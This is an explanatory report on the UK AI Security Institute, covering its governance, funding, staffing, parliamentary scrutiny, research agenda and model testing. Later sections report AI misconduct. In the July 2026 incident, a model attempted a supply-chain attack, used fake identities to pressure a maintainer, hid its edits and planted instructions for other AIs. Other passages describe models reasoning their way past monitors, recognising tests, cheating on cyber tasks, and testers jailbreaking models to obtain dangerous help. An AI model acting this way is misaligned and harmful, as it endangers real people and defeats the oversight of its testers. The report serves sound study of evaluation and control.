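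The AI Now Institute, an American research group that is often critical of the AI industry, responded to the change in *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf, welcomed signs that the AI Security Institute might investigate the security risks of AI. But she warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could clear systems for defence use before they were ready. She wanted evaluators to be insulated from industry partnerships, which Kyle had described as the root of the AI Security Institute's work.

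By May 2026 the institute's researchers had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested, according to the Indian Express, so they have not simply been approving companies' products. But Khlaaf's point about insulation still applies, because the researchers need the companies' cooperation to test a model before its release.

### What it means to be part of a ministry

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal identity separate from the government. Its official listing describes it as part of the Cabinet Office, and it was previously a directorate of DSIT. Its parent department therefore employs its staff and is responsible for its contracts.

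Hogarth, a technology investor, chairs the institute, and its advisory board includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and figures from national security. Hogarth and the advisers can offer advice and lend their reputations, but they do not have the legal duties of a charity's trustees or the powers of ARIA's board. They could not refuse the institute's new name or remit, whereas the Turing's trustees had the legal right to refuse Kyle's demands.

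The director is a senior civil servant who advises ministers and carries out their decisions. In *Director AISI*, the AI Security Institute's job advert from June 2026, the government asked for someone capable of "holding difficult positions with senior stakeholders where evidence demands it". The director can do that in private, but ministers have the final say, and a civil servant cannot campaign against them in public.

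This arrangement lets the institute's researchers work with the intelligence agencies and its leaders take warnings straight to ministers. A charity or university would find both harder. Freedom of information law also covers AISI but not ARIA, although officials can withhold material if releasing it would harm national security or a company's commercial interests.

### The people in charge

A director and a chief research officer of equal rank lead the institute. The director is responsible for policy, national security and operations, and the chief research officer for the science. The advert did not name the chief research officer. Under this arrangement, the person who deals with ministers and companies does not direct the research alone, but two people are jointly responsible if something goes wrong.

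Henry de Zoete became director in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). He had led the work of setting up the institute as Sunak's AI adviser, a role he held until July 2024, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. DSIT hired him as a part-time adviser in March 2026. Trendall's *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (2026) reported at the time that he had also founded a company that helped households with their bills, advised the Conservative minister Michael Gove and run the digital side of the Vote Leave campaign. A Labour government has put a former Conservative adviser in charge, which suggests that the institute has support in both main parties.

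De Zoete was the third director in less than a year. The founding director, Oliver Ilott, moved up to run AI policy at DSIT in autumn 2025. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, then took over as interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Beaumont has since returned to GCHQ. The government was already advertising for a permanent director in early June, about seven weeks before Burnham abolished DSIT, so the reorganisation does not explain the change of director. The expected term is at least three years, though this is not a contractual commitment.

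Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer when de Zoete was appointed. He has been at the institute since it was a taskforce, when he was head of safety, and later led its research and evaluation teams as a deputy director, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*.

The biggest loss was probably Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, who helped build the institute's technical research and had earlier led work on governance at OpenAI. From August 2025 she was also the prime minister's AI adviser, splitting her time between Downing Street and the institute and reporting directly to the prime minister and Kyle (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). She gave up both jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She is now the institute's vice-chair, a security adviser to Burnham's AI Taskforce and a part-time fellow at Stanford University,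 according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The government had not named her successor as adviser when it announced the change.

### The budget

The AI Security Institute says on its *About* page that its funding is £66 million per financial year. The other figures come from government announcements and are not quite consistent.

| Source of the figure | Amount | Years covered | Average per year |
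|---|---|---|---|
| Spending review, June 2025 | £240m | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60m |
| AISI's web page, June 2026 | £66m | Each financial year | £66m |
| Budget, October 2026 | An additional £120m | Not stated | £40m, if spread over 2027/28 to 2029/30 |

The £240 million was part of DSIT's £2 billion for the AI action plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, and Highways Magazine reported that the £2 billion covers four years. At £66 million a year, the institute would cost £264 million over that time, £24 million more than the government had promised. It may receive some money from elsewhere in the department, or the £66 million may apply only to some years.

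An Associated Press report of 30 November 2026, carried in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), put the American equivalent's $10 million at about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget. That implies a budget of about $80 million, or £60 million, which matches the spending review. In May, the New York Times reported that the institute had £360 million of government money behind it. The newspaper was probably adding the money spent since 2023 to the £240 million. The £240 million and the new £120 million also add up to £360 million, but this must be a coincidence, because the newspaper published its figure five months before the Budget.

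HM Treasury announced the additional £120 million on 24 October 2026, for testing new AI systems and developing technical standards. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the Budget confirmed the amount four days later. Neither source gives the years the money covers. The AI Economics Institute, funded in the same package, got its money over three years. If AISI's funding also covers three years, its budget will rise from about £60 million to about £100 million in 2027/28. The extra £40 million a year would pay for 200 more people at £200,000 each, including pensions and overheads, which would double the staff.

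Industry also wanted the increase. techUK had asked for more AISI funding in its pre-Budget submission and called the result "a welcome win". Companies benefit when a government tester finds faults in their models before criminals do. They also have an interest in a well-funded institute that works with them and has no power to fine them.

The cash figures do not include the institute's priority access to the public supercomputers, which the government values at more than £1.5 billion. This access means the institute does not have to buy all its computing power on the open market. The institute also awards grants through its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended. By June 2026 the project had awarded more than £27 million to over 60 teams around the world.

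Because AISI is part of a department, its funding can change without a vote on the institute itself. Ministers could move funds to another priority during the year, and outsiders might not notice until the department published its accounts, if at all.

### Staff and pay

The institute had about 200 staff in June 2026, more than 100 of them technical. The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees the month before, probably counting only the technical staff. The government calls the technical staff the largest technical team in any government working on AI safety and security. Some used to inspect weapons or break codes, and others came from universities and AI companies.

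AISI's staff are civil servants, but it has changed some of the usual rules to hire specialists. It can recruit people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers*. Applicants for other jobs must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Security vetting restricts foreign researchers more, because standard clearance usually requires at least two years' recent residence in Britain and the highest level usually requires ten. Researchers who are new to Britain may therefore have to wait years to work on the institute's most secret projects.

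Technical staff receive a base salary and a "technical talent allowance". The allowance is ordinary pay that lets the institute offer more than civil service grades would permit. But the government's pension contribution is 28.97% of the base salary and does not cover the allowance. A researcher with a base salary of £60,000 and an allowance of £40,000 would get a contribution of about £17,400, while a manager with a base salary of £100,000 would get £28,970.

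The director's job was advertised with a salary of £100,000 to £162,500. Leading AI companies offer experienced researchers considerably more, and often add shares that can be worth more than the salary. A ministry cannot offer shares. The institute competes on other things, including early access to several companies' models, freedom to publish, and influence on government. Xander Davies, a Harvard graduate who leads the team that tries to break models' safeguards, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco, according to the Indian Express.

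People who join for the mission may leave if the work becomes too stressful. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several employees had taken sick leave because of stress, according to a summary in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*. The causes included a punishing schedule for testing unreleased models and fear of how quickly the technology was advancing. A former employee said that believing you are working on the world's most important problem can lead to a stressful and sometimes toxic culture. The sources were anonymous, and the summary says many researchers were leaving but gives no number.

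Departures among senior scientists are easier to confirm. Geoffrey Irving was still listed as chief scientist in June 2026, but by November the careers page listed him as the former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. In the weeks after the government promised more money in the Budget, the page had no openings for technical staff. That may only be a pause between hiring rounds, since the institute had been recruiting for Davies's field until the end of September.

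### How Parliament checks it

When Kyle changed the institute's name, he promised to keep both Houses of Parliament updated on its work (Kyle). Members can also question ministers, but the answers are not always informative. In March 2026 a member of the Lords asked what the government was doing to strengthen the institute's capacity and resources. Lloyd's reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), listed the institute's international partnerships but gave no budget or staff figures.

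Select committees, the groups of MPs who scrutinise government, can press harder. The Business and Trade Committee held the last public hearing of its inquiry into AI and the workforce on 8 July 2026, with Narayan among the witnesses, according to the committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). That month it asked to meet AISI before finishing its work, but got no confirmation for almost two months. The institute then offered a date during the autumn party conferences, when Parliament does not sit.

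On 7 September the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained in a letter to de Zoete that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). He said the meeting was central to the inquiry, asked for a date when MPs would be at Westminster and requested an answer by 15 September. He copied the letter to Narayan. No reply was public by early December 2026.

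The request arrived in the month when Burnham abolished DSIT, and the institute then changed directors during Parliament's summer break, which is an innocent explanation for the delay. But a body with 200 staff should be able to answer a letter while its leadership changes, and the committee had its own deadline.

Byrne's committee later questioned executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta on 13 October. OpenAI's representative told MPs that the company was not "racing to the bottom" and had scrapped the release of a model over safety concerns, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. MPs cannot test a claim like that themselves, and AISI is the public body best placed to help them judge it, so its slowness in arranging a meeting mattered.

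It is also unclear which committee should take the lead. Committees generally oversee particular departments, and AISI has left the department that the science committee used to oversee. The business committee covers BIST, where Narayan holds one of his two posts, but the institute is now in the Cabinet Office. Several committees may therefore send AISI requests while none follows its budget and staffing from year to year.

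Even when officials do give evidence, they speak for their ministers under long-standing government guidance. The prime minister also answers for the institute in the Commons, and can do so in general terms. On 9 September the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help to solve them. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson then said the institute was still working closely with Anthropic, but did not say whether the company had withheld the model.

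Burnham was more forthcoming on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the other committees. He read parts of a letter AISI had sent him that weekend. The institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. He also announced a new Cabinet committee on AI. This is the best evidence so far that being near the prime minister gives the institute influence. It also shows the drawback, since MPs heard the warning because Burnham decided to share it, and he chose which passages to read.

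Ministers could improve oversight of AISI without passing a law by instructing it to send Parliament a yearly report on its spending, staff departures and main findings, and by naming one committee to examine the report. The institute currently publishes its budget and staff figures on a web page and in a job advert.

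## How does the AI Security Institute choose its research and test models?

Ministers set the remit of the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its staff published a research agenda in May 2025, three months after Peter Kyle renamed the institute.

### The research agenda

The agenda groups the work mainly by the kind of harm AI could cause. The areas include cyber-attacks, crime, AI systems that act without supervision, AI's influence on people's opinions, and society's ability to cope, according to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap*. Chemical and biological weapons are another priority. UK AISI called the agenda a snapshot and said it could not publish all its methods and objectives because the work was too sensitive.

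The National Cyber Security Centre and the government's defence scientists work closely with the institute, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. These agencies can point researchers towards threats that appear only in secret intelligence. But outsiders cannot tell whether an area of research has grown because the danger increased or because an agency asked for the work.

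The institute also studies subjects that have little to do with weapons or spies. Its *Updates on AISI's work* lists a pilot study from February 2026 on how much AI raises productivity in common office tasks. Later entries cover how a question's wording affects a model's tendency to flatter the user, and whether chatbots disclose that they are AI when asked.

UK AISI says its alignment team, which works on making AI systems behave as people intend, chooses problems by first sketching a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The team then looks for steps in the argument that nobody can yet support, and turns each gap into a narrower problem for specialists in an existing field. For example, an argument may depend on people being able to check the work of an AI that knows more than they do. A theoretical computer scientist can study when such checking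 is possible without knowing much about current AI models.

Ministers can still reorder the institute's priorities. On 22 September 2026 Andy Burnham told the United Nations that Britain would work towards standards for developing the most capable AI securely and openly. Three weeks later the institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which set out the technical practices it thought companies most urgently needed. The institute argued that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model. It wants to help companies agree on good practice that could later become formal standards, but it does not plan to impose requirements.

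Companies have some influence too. The institute has research partnerships with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the voice AI company ElevenLabs. The May 2026 agreement with Microsoft covers tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Partners can offer expertise that a ministry lacks, but these agreements are an example of the closeness to companies that Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute had warned about.

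### Grants for outside researchers

AISI also funds work by researchers elsewhere. In October 2024 it invited bids of up to £200,000 for work on how society can withstand the effects of AI, and it announced 20 winners in April 2025. A later Challenge Fund offered £5 million in grants, also capped at £200,000 each, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

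The Alignment Project is much larger, and opened with £15 million, according to Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme*. By February 2026 new partners had helped raise the total to £27 million, and the institute had announced the first 60 projects.

The institute sets the questions and lets bidders choose the methods. According to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, each project must address at least one of two problems: how to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. The call sought researchers from fields such as cryptography, cognitive science and computational complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are for computers to solve. Setting the questions gives the institute's staff more influence over the subject than EPSRC had when it let bidders for SOFAIR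 and BOLD propose almost any fundamental research. The approach is closer to ARIA's, in which a director writes a thesis and then looks for teams.

### Capability, safeguard and behaviour tests

A capability test measures what a model can do without restrictions. The developer's filters would hide some of that ability, so AISI, as a trusted tester, can switch them off. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities.

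A safeguard test measures how much effort it takes to get past the protections that stop a model from giving dangerous help. The Indian Express described one in which four of the institute's experts asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. It refused at first, but produced a recipe after their software sent it thousands of automated queries. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, so the time testers need is more informative than whether they succeed. Protections that take specialists six hours to get past will stop most casual users.

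Open-weight models need a different kind of safeguard, because users can remove any filters. One idea is to take dangerous material out of the data before training. In October 2026 the institute reported that this kept the targeted knowledge out of open protein models without doing much other damage. However, users might be able to restore that knowledge by training the model further.

A behaviour test examines what a model does on its own initiative while it works on an ordinary task. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether models sabotaged safety research while acting as coding assistants inside an AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models, though two, both made by Anthropic, often refused to help. UK AISI cautioned that the method could miss sabotage by a sophisticated model, which might act only when confident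 of success, so a test that finds no sabotage is weaker evidence than one that does.

### One test from access to report

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for testing. In effect, it mainly tested whether someone with the model and a way into a company's network could take it over without a skilled hacker's help.

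One of the two types of task the testers used was the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of the institute's results on the blog AppSec Adventures.

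The other type is a cyber range, a simulated network on which an attack takes many linked steps. A range called The Last Ones imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps, from the first exploration to full control. The institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

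The 20 hours are an estimated human baseline, which helps readers interpret the score but is weaker than one from timing real hackers on the same range. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, so the average number of steps is a better guide to the model's ability.

A month later the institute tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The better evidence of progress is that the newer version was the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

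After a run, testers have to work out how the model got its result. An agent can take hundreds of steps, and people struggle to read them all, so the institute has written software that searches the transcripts, the full records of what a model did. One such tool, Transect, helps testers decide which parts to examine closely and check their interpretation against the transcript.

The company also receives the findings. Xander Davies, who leads the safeguard tests, said companies try to fix the problems and report back. The institute published its Mythos Preview results six days after Anthropic's announcement. It warned that the ranges had no defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended network. It plans to build ranges that detect attacks and respond while they are under way.

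### What the tests have found

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was the institute's first public overview of its results and drew on tests since November 2023. Performance in some areas was doubling every eight months, and models were rapidly overtaking human experts. The institute's 2026 results suggest that progress has sped up. In one set of cyber tests, the length of tasks that models could complete alone was doubling every few months, and the newest models were ahead of that trend.

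Open models, which anyone can download, are also catching up. In 2026 the institute found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Companies can restrict access to a closed model, but this gives only about half a year's protection if an open model can do the same things by then.

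The institute also compares AI with people at persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study by the institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This human baseline is stronger than the estimate for The Last Ones because the researchers compared AI with skilled people. The donations show that AI changed what people did as well as what they said they thought. But donating is a quick decision, and the result may not apply to long-held political beliefs.

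Two of the institute's findings make its cyber results harder to interpret. Testers normally limit how much computing power a model can use on a task, and the institute found that raising the limit changes both the measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. Scores from different years are therefore comparable only if the limits were similar. In July 2026 the institute also reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability tests. A model that reaches the flag by an unintended shortcut can get the same score as one that breaks in.

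### The July 2026 incident

On the morning of 28 July, a week after that report on cheating, the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. They found that Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Within an hour of the alert, staff stopped the tests and isolated the machines. The behaviour had begun on 25 July, so it went unnoticed for up to three days.

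The institute ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges. In ten of those runs, agents went beyond the task and took 19 actions against real people and organisations, according to its *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, hiding malicious code in software that other people use. It researched the project's maintainers, the people who approve changes, and created several fake identities to press one of them to accept its code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent messages and files to real people and left hidden instructions for AI systems that might read them.

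One agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge. Agents in later runs found and used the accounts and files it had left behind.

The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in a secure environment. The institute found that no harm resulted, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

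The institute's own choices had made the attack possible. To measure the most an attacker could get out of a model, it had given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' filters against hacking. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because that had seemed unnecessary with models trained to behave well. In some runs, faulty instructions had also led the agent to treat going beyond its limits as the only way to solve the task. But agents attacked outsiders even in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

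Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* accused the institute of losing control of the models, but praised its technical report as thorough. The institute's report had stressed that no model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment that separates an agent from other systems. The agents used only the access they had, but nobody was monitoring what they did with it. Four months earlier, the institute's researchers had published a test of whether agents could break out of their sandboxes, but they had paid less attention to the harm an agent could do without breaking out.

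### What the institute changed

The institute published its report on 4 August, a week after it discovered the problem. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users they had contacted. It also paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised to make three changes before resuming them.

In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, published on 1 October 2026, UK AISI announced that it had changed how it runs tests, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its testing. Staff must now justify internet access for each test, and network controls limit what an agent can reach. Software also monitors tests as they run and can flag or block an agent that goes too far. Test designers must assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, and check that it can solve the task in the intended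 way.

The institute had also searched about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests, containing almost four million messages, for similar behaviour that staff had missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The institute is sharing the July transcripts with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for an independent review.

These are sensible precautions, but they came late for a body that advises others on AI security. The institute admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. Its prompt disclosure is to its credit, because other testers and companies dealing with similar incidents could act on the warning.

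### Replaying the attack

The new controls address what a model can reach, not why Mythos 5 attacked a stranger. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation to try to find out why.

An agent on a long task eventually produces more text than it can handle at once, so software replaces the record with a summary for the agent to continue from. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue, using simulated responses in place of the internet. In separate trials, they asked it directly about the maintainer.

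With about four pieces of evidence added, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 trials. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. When they also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25. The instruction worked much better than evidence alone, but testers can't rely on an instruction that fails 12% of the time.

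Mythos 5 often defended itself by arguing that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers identified 15 kinds of argument that they judged clearly invalid. The most common was that an AI must be running the project because it contained a file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Mythos 5 sometimes treated the date, 2026, as evidence that its surroundings were fake.

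Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. A model that was just bad at weighing evidence should have made some mistakes in the other direction. Less capable Anthropic models also made fewer of these arguments, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers called this "motivated reasoning". They suspected that training rewarded models for finishing tasks and so favoured those that reached convenient conclusions. They described their evidence as indirect because they did not know how Anthropic had trained the model.

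This makes models harder to supervise. Companies use monitoring software that checks an agent's written reasoning for signs of bad intent. Anthropic had found that its monitor would probably have missed an earlier Mythos 5 incident, because the model had convinced itself that its actions were harmless.

Anthropic published its own investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day, 23 October. The company described the model's behaviour as concerning and examined what it revealed about how reliably the model acts as people intend. Anthropic's first response, in August, had focused on how to test such agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By October both Anthropic and the institute accepted that the model was also at fault. UK AISI's *Investigating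 alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) added that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves.

### Was it only Mythos 5?

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each challenge gave the model a target it was allowed to attack and, after several failed attempts, a chance to attack someone else. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

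| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
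| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it predicted that the attack would fail. A more capable model that reasoned the same way might go ahead. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs and would probably have scored higher if the runs had been longer.

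The rates depend heavily on the test. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic's own simulations found severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs by Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The institute's figures were 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 60% for Mythos 5. Both sets of results show a large improvement, but neither measures how often a model would attack someone in ordinary use.

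The institute's test also relied on Anthropic's technology. The researchers used their own version of Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic had helped create. Claude Opus 5, one of the models being compared, ran the simulations and graded the results. That could have biased the comparison between companies, and the researchers did not list it as a limitation.

### Models that recognise a test

The institute and Anthropic disagree about why the company's newer models did better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have been trained better, or they may be better at recognising a test. Järviniemi and colleagues could not rule out the second explanation, because the newer models wrote much more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test of their behaviour.

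If a model detects that its behaviour is being tested, it may act better than it would in real use, and the test will underestimate the danger. The test will overestimate the danger if the model detects only that its surroundings are simulated, treats its actions as harmless, and does things it would avoid in the real world.

Mythos 5's output mentioned a possible behaviour test in only 2% of runs, so its 60% result is unlikely to come from behaving well because it suspected a test. GPT-6 Astra's 32% result is harder to interpret. In 89% of its runs, its output stated that the tool responses were fabricated, and it might have been more careful with real ones. Its attacks still went beyond the task it had been given.

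More realistic tests would help, but the most realistic ones give the model real internet access, which is how Mythos 5 reached the maintainer. The institute now controls access more tightly, so it will depend more on simulations, which models are getting better at spotting. Even small clues are hard to hide. In April 2026 the institute ran an AI agent called OpenClaw inside one of its sandboxes. Despite the testers' precautions, the agent named the institute, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

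The institute's researchers therefore check whether a model recognises a test, as well as how it behaves. They search its reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, and afterwards ask it what it thinks the test was for. When asked, Mythos 5 identified a behaviour test 45% of the time, far more often than it had raised the idea while working. A model may not write down everything that affects its actions, so rarely mentioning a test does not prove that it was unaware of one. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the July replay because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust the result.

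They recommend that testers take harmful behaviour seriously even when a model describes its surroundings as fake, because models also describe real surroundings that way. OpenAI found such reasoning in 0.76% of the internal work it examined. The share is small, but companies run agents on a vast number of tasks. A model that attacks only when its reasoning treats people as fake could still attack real people.

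## What can the AI Security Institute do if a company refuses access or a model looks dangerous?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot make a company hand over a model or stop it from releasing one. Henry de Zoete, its director, told Liam Byrne's committee of MPs on 13 October 2026 that AISI does not certify, approve or reject models. The committee then asked Cat Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, whether the whole system was voluntary. She said that for the moment it was, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026).

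### Access by agreement

Companies first promised access at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Inflection AI agreed to "deepen access" to their most advanced models so that governments could help test them before release, according to Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. Sunak argued that Britain should understand AI before regulating it.

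According to Computer Weekly, MPs on the science committee were worried in May 2024 by reports that the institute could not get access to some developers' models. They wanted the next government to publicly name any developer that held a model back, according to Wired-Gov. Naming developers would have needed no new law, but ministers chose secrecy. In a written answer of 14 January 2026, Narayan, the AI minister, refused to say whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had supplied their latest models. He said the government gave no "running commentary" on access, for commercial and security reasons. A company that refuses access therefore faces no embarrassment unless someone leaks the refusal.

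Ministers have been just as consistent about the institute's powers. In July 2025, an MP asked whether the government planned to give it statutory powers. Feryal Clark, the minister who replied, promised none and said that most AI should be regulated "at the point of use". Under that approach, existing regulators oversee how a hospital or bank uses AI, and nobody has to approve the model itself.

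Another MP asked what the government could do to delay or ban a model that AISI thought could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Narayan cited the Procurement Act 2023, which can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts, and the laws on chemical and biological incidents. Those laws could punish someone who made a weapon with a model's help, but he named no law that could stop the model's release.

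### Grok and the limits of testing

Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, told the Commons on 20 May 2026 that the institute's pre-release analysis had not prevented Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. She asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Narayan replied that some of those images were illegal under existing law and that the government would enforce it, according to Westminster Brief. He also pointed to new powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to bring unregulated chatbots under rules on illegal content.

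Her example shows that testing leaves large gaps, but not that the institute failed a test. Narayan had refused to discuss xAI in January, so the public does not know whether AISI saw the relevant model before release. A law giving the institute access for its work on weapons, hacking and crime would not necessarily have made it look for sexualised images of adults. Regulators can deal with such images after they appear, but acting afterwards is much less satisfactory for a biological weapon.

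### What happens when a model looks dangerous

AISI can share its findings with the developer, warn ministers and publish its results. It did all three with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Two days after AISI published its results, the government sent business leaders an open letter about the increased risk of cyber-attacks and what to do about it (Farrell, 2026, *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*). But Anthropic was already keeping the model from the public, so the case does not show what would happen if a company disagreed with the institute.

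Byrne's committee asked about that in October. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said the company would treat a warning from AISI or the intelligence agencies as a top priority, and could halt a model's training or release. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said his company would withdraw a model if AISI or the agencies gave it convincing evidence of danger, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. Under both promises, the company judges the evidence. Both men warned that their companies cannot always switch off a model that runs on another firm's computers.

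As evidence that it takes such decisions seriously, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it had scrapped. Duff Gordon told MPs that the model "didn't refuse enough", LBC reported. Scrapping it was costly and counts in the company's favour. But OpenAI made the decision itself, by its own standard, and another developer with the same results could have gone ahead.

### The 2026 access dispute

The American government has voluntary testing agreements like Britain's. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examine their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

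On 2 June the White House published an executive order that went further, asking developers for a preview of certain models before any other partner saw them. The preview is voluntary, and a classified threshold determines which models it covers, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI.

Ten days later the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off every customer to avoid breaking the order, and the models were off the market for several weeks. Lloyd told the Lords on 16 June that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release. AISI was using Mythos 5 again by late July, when the model attacked outsiders during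 the institute's tests.

The Financial Times reported in August that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risk that Britain would lose access permanently, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

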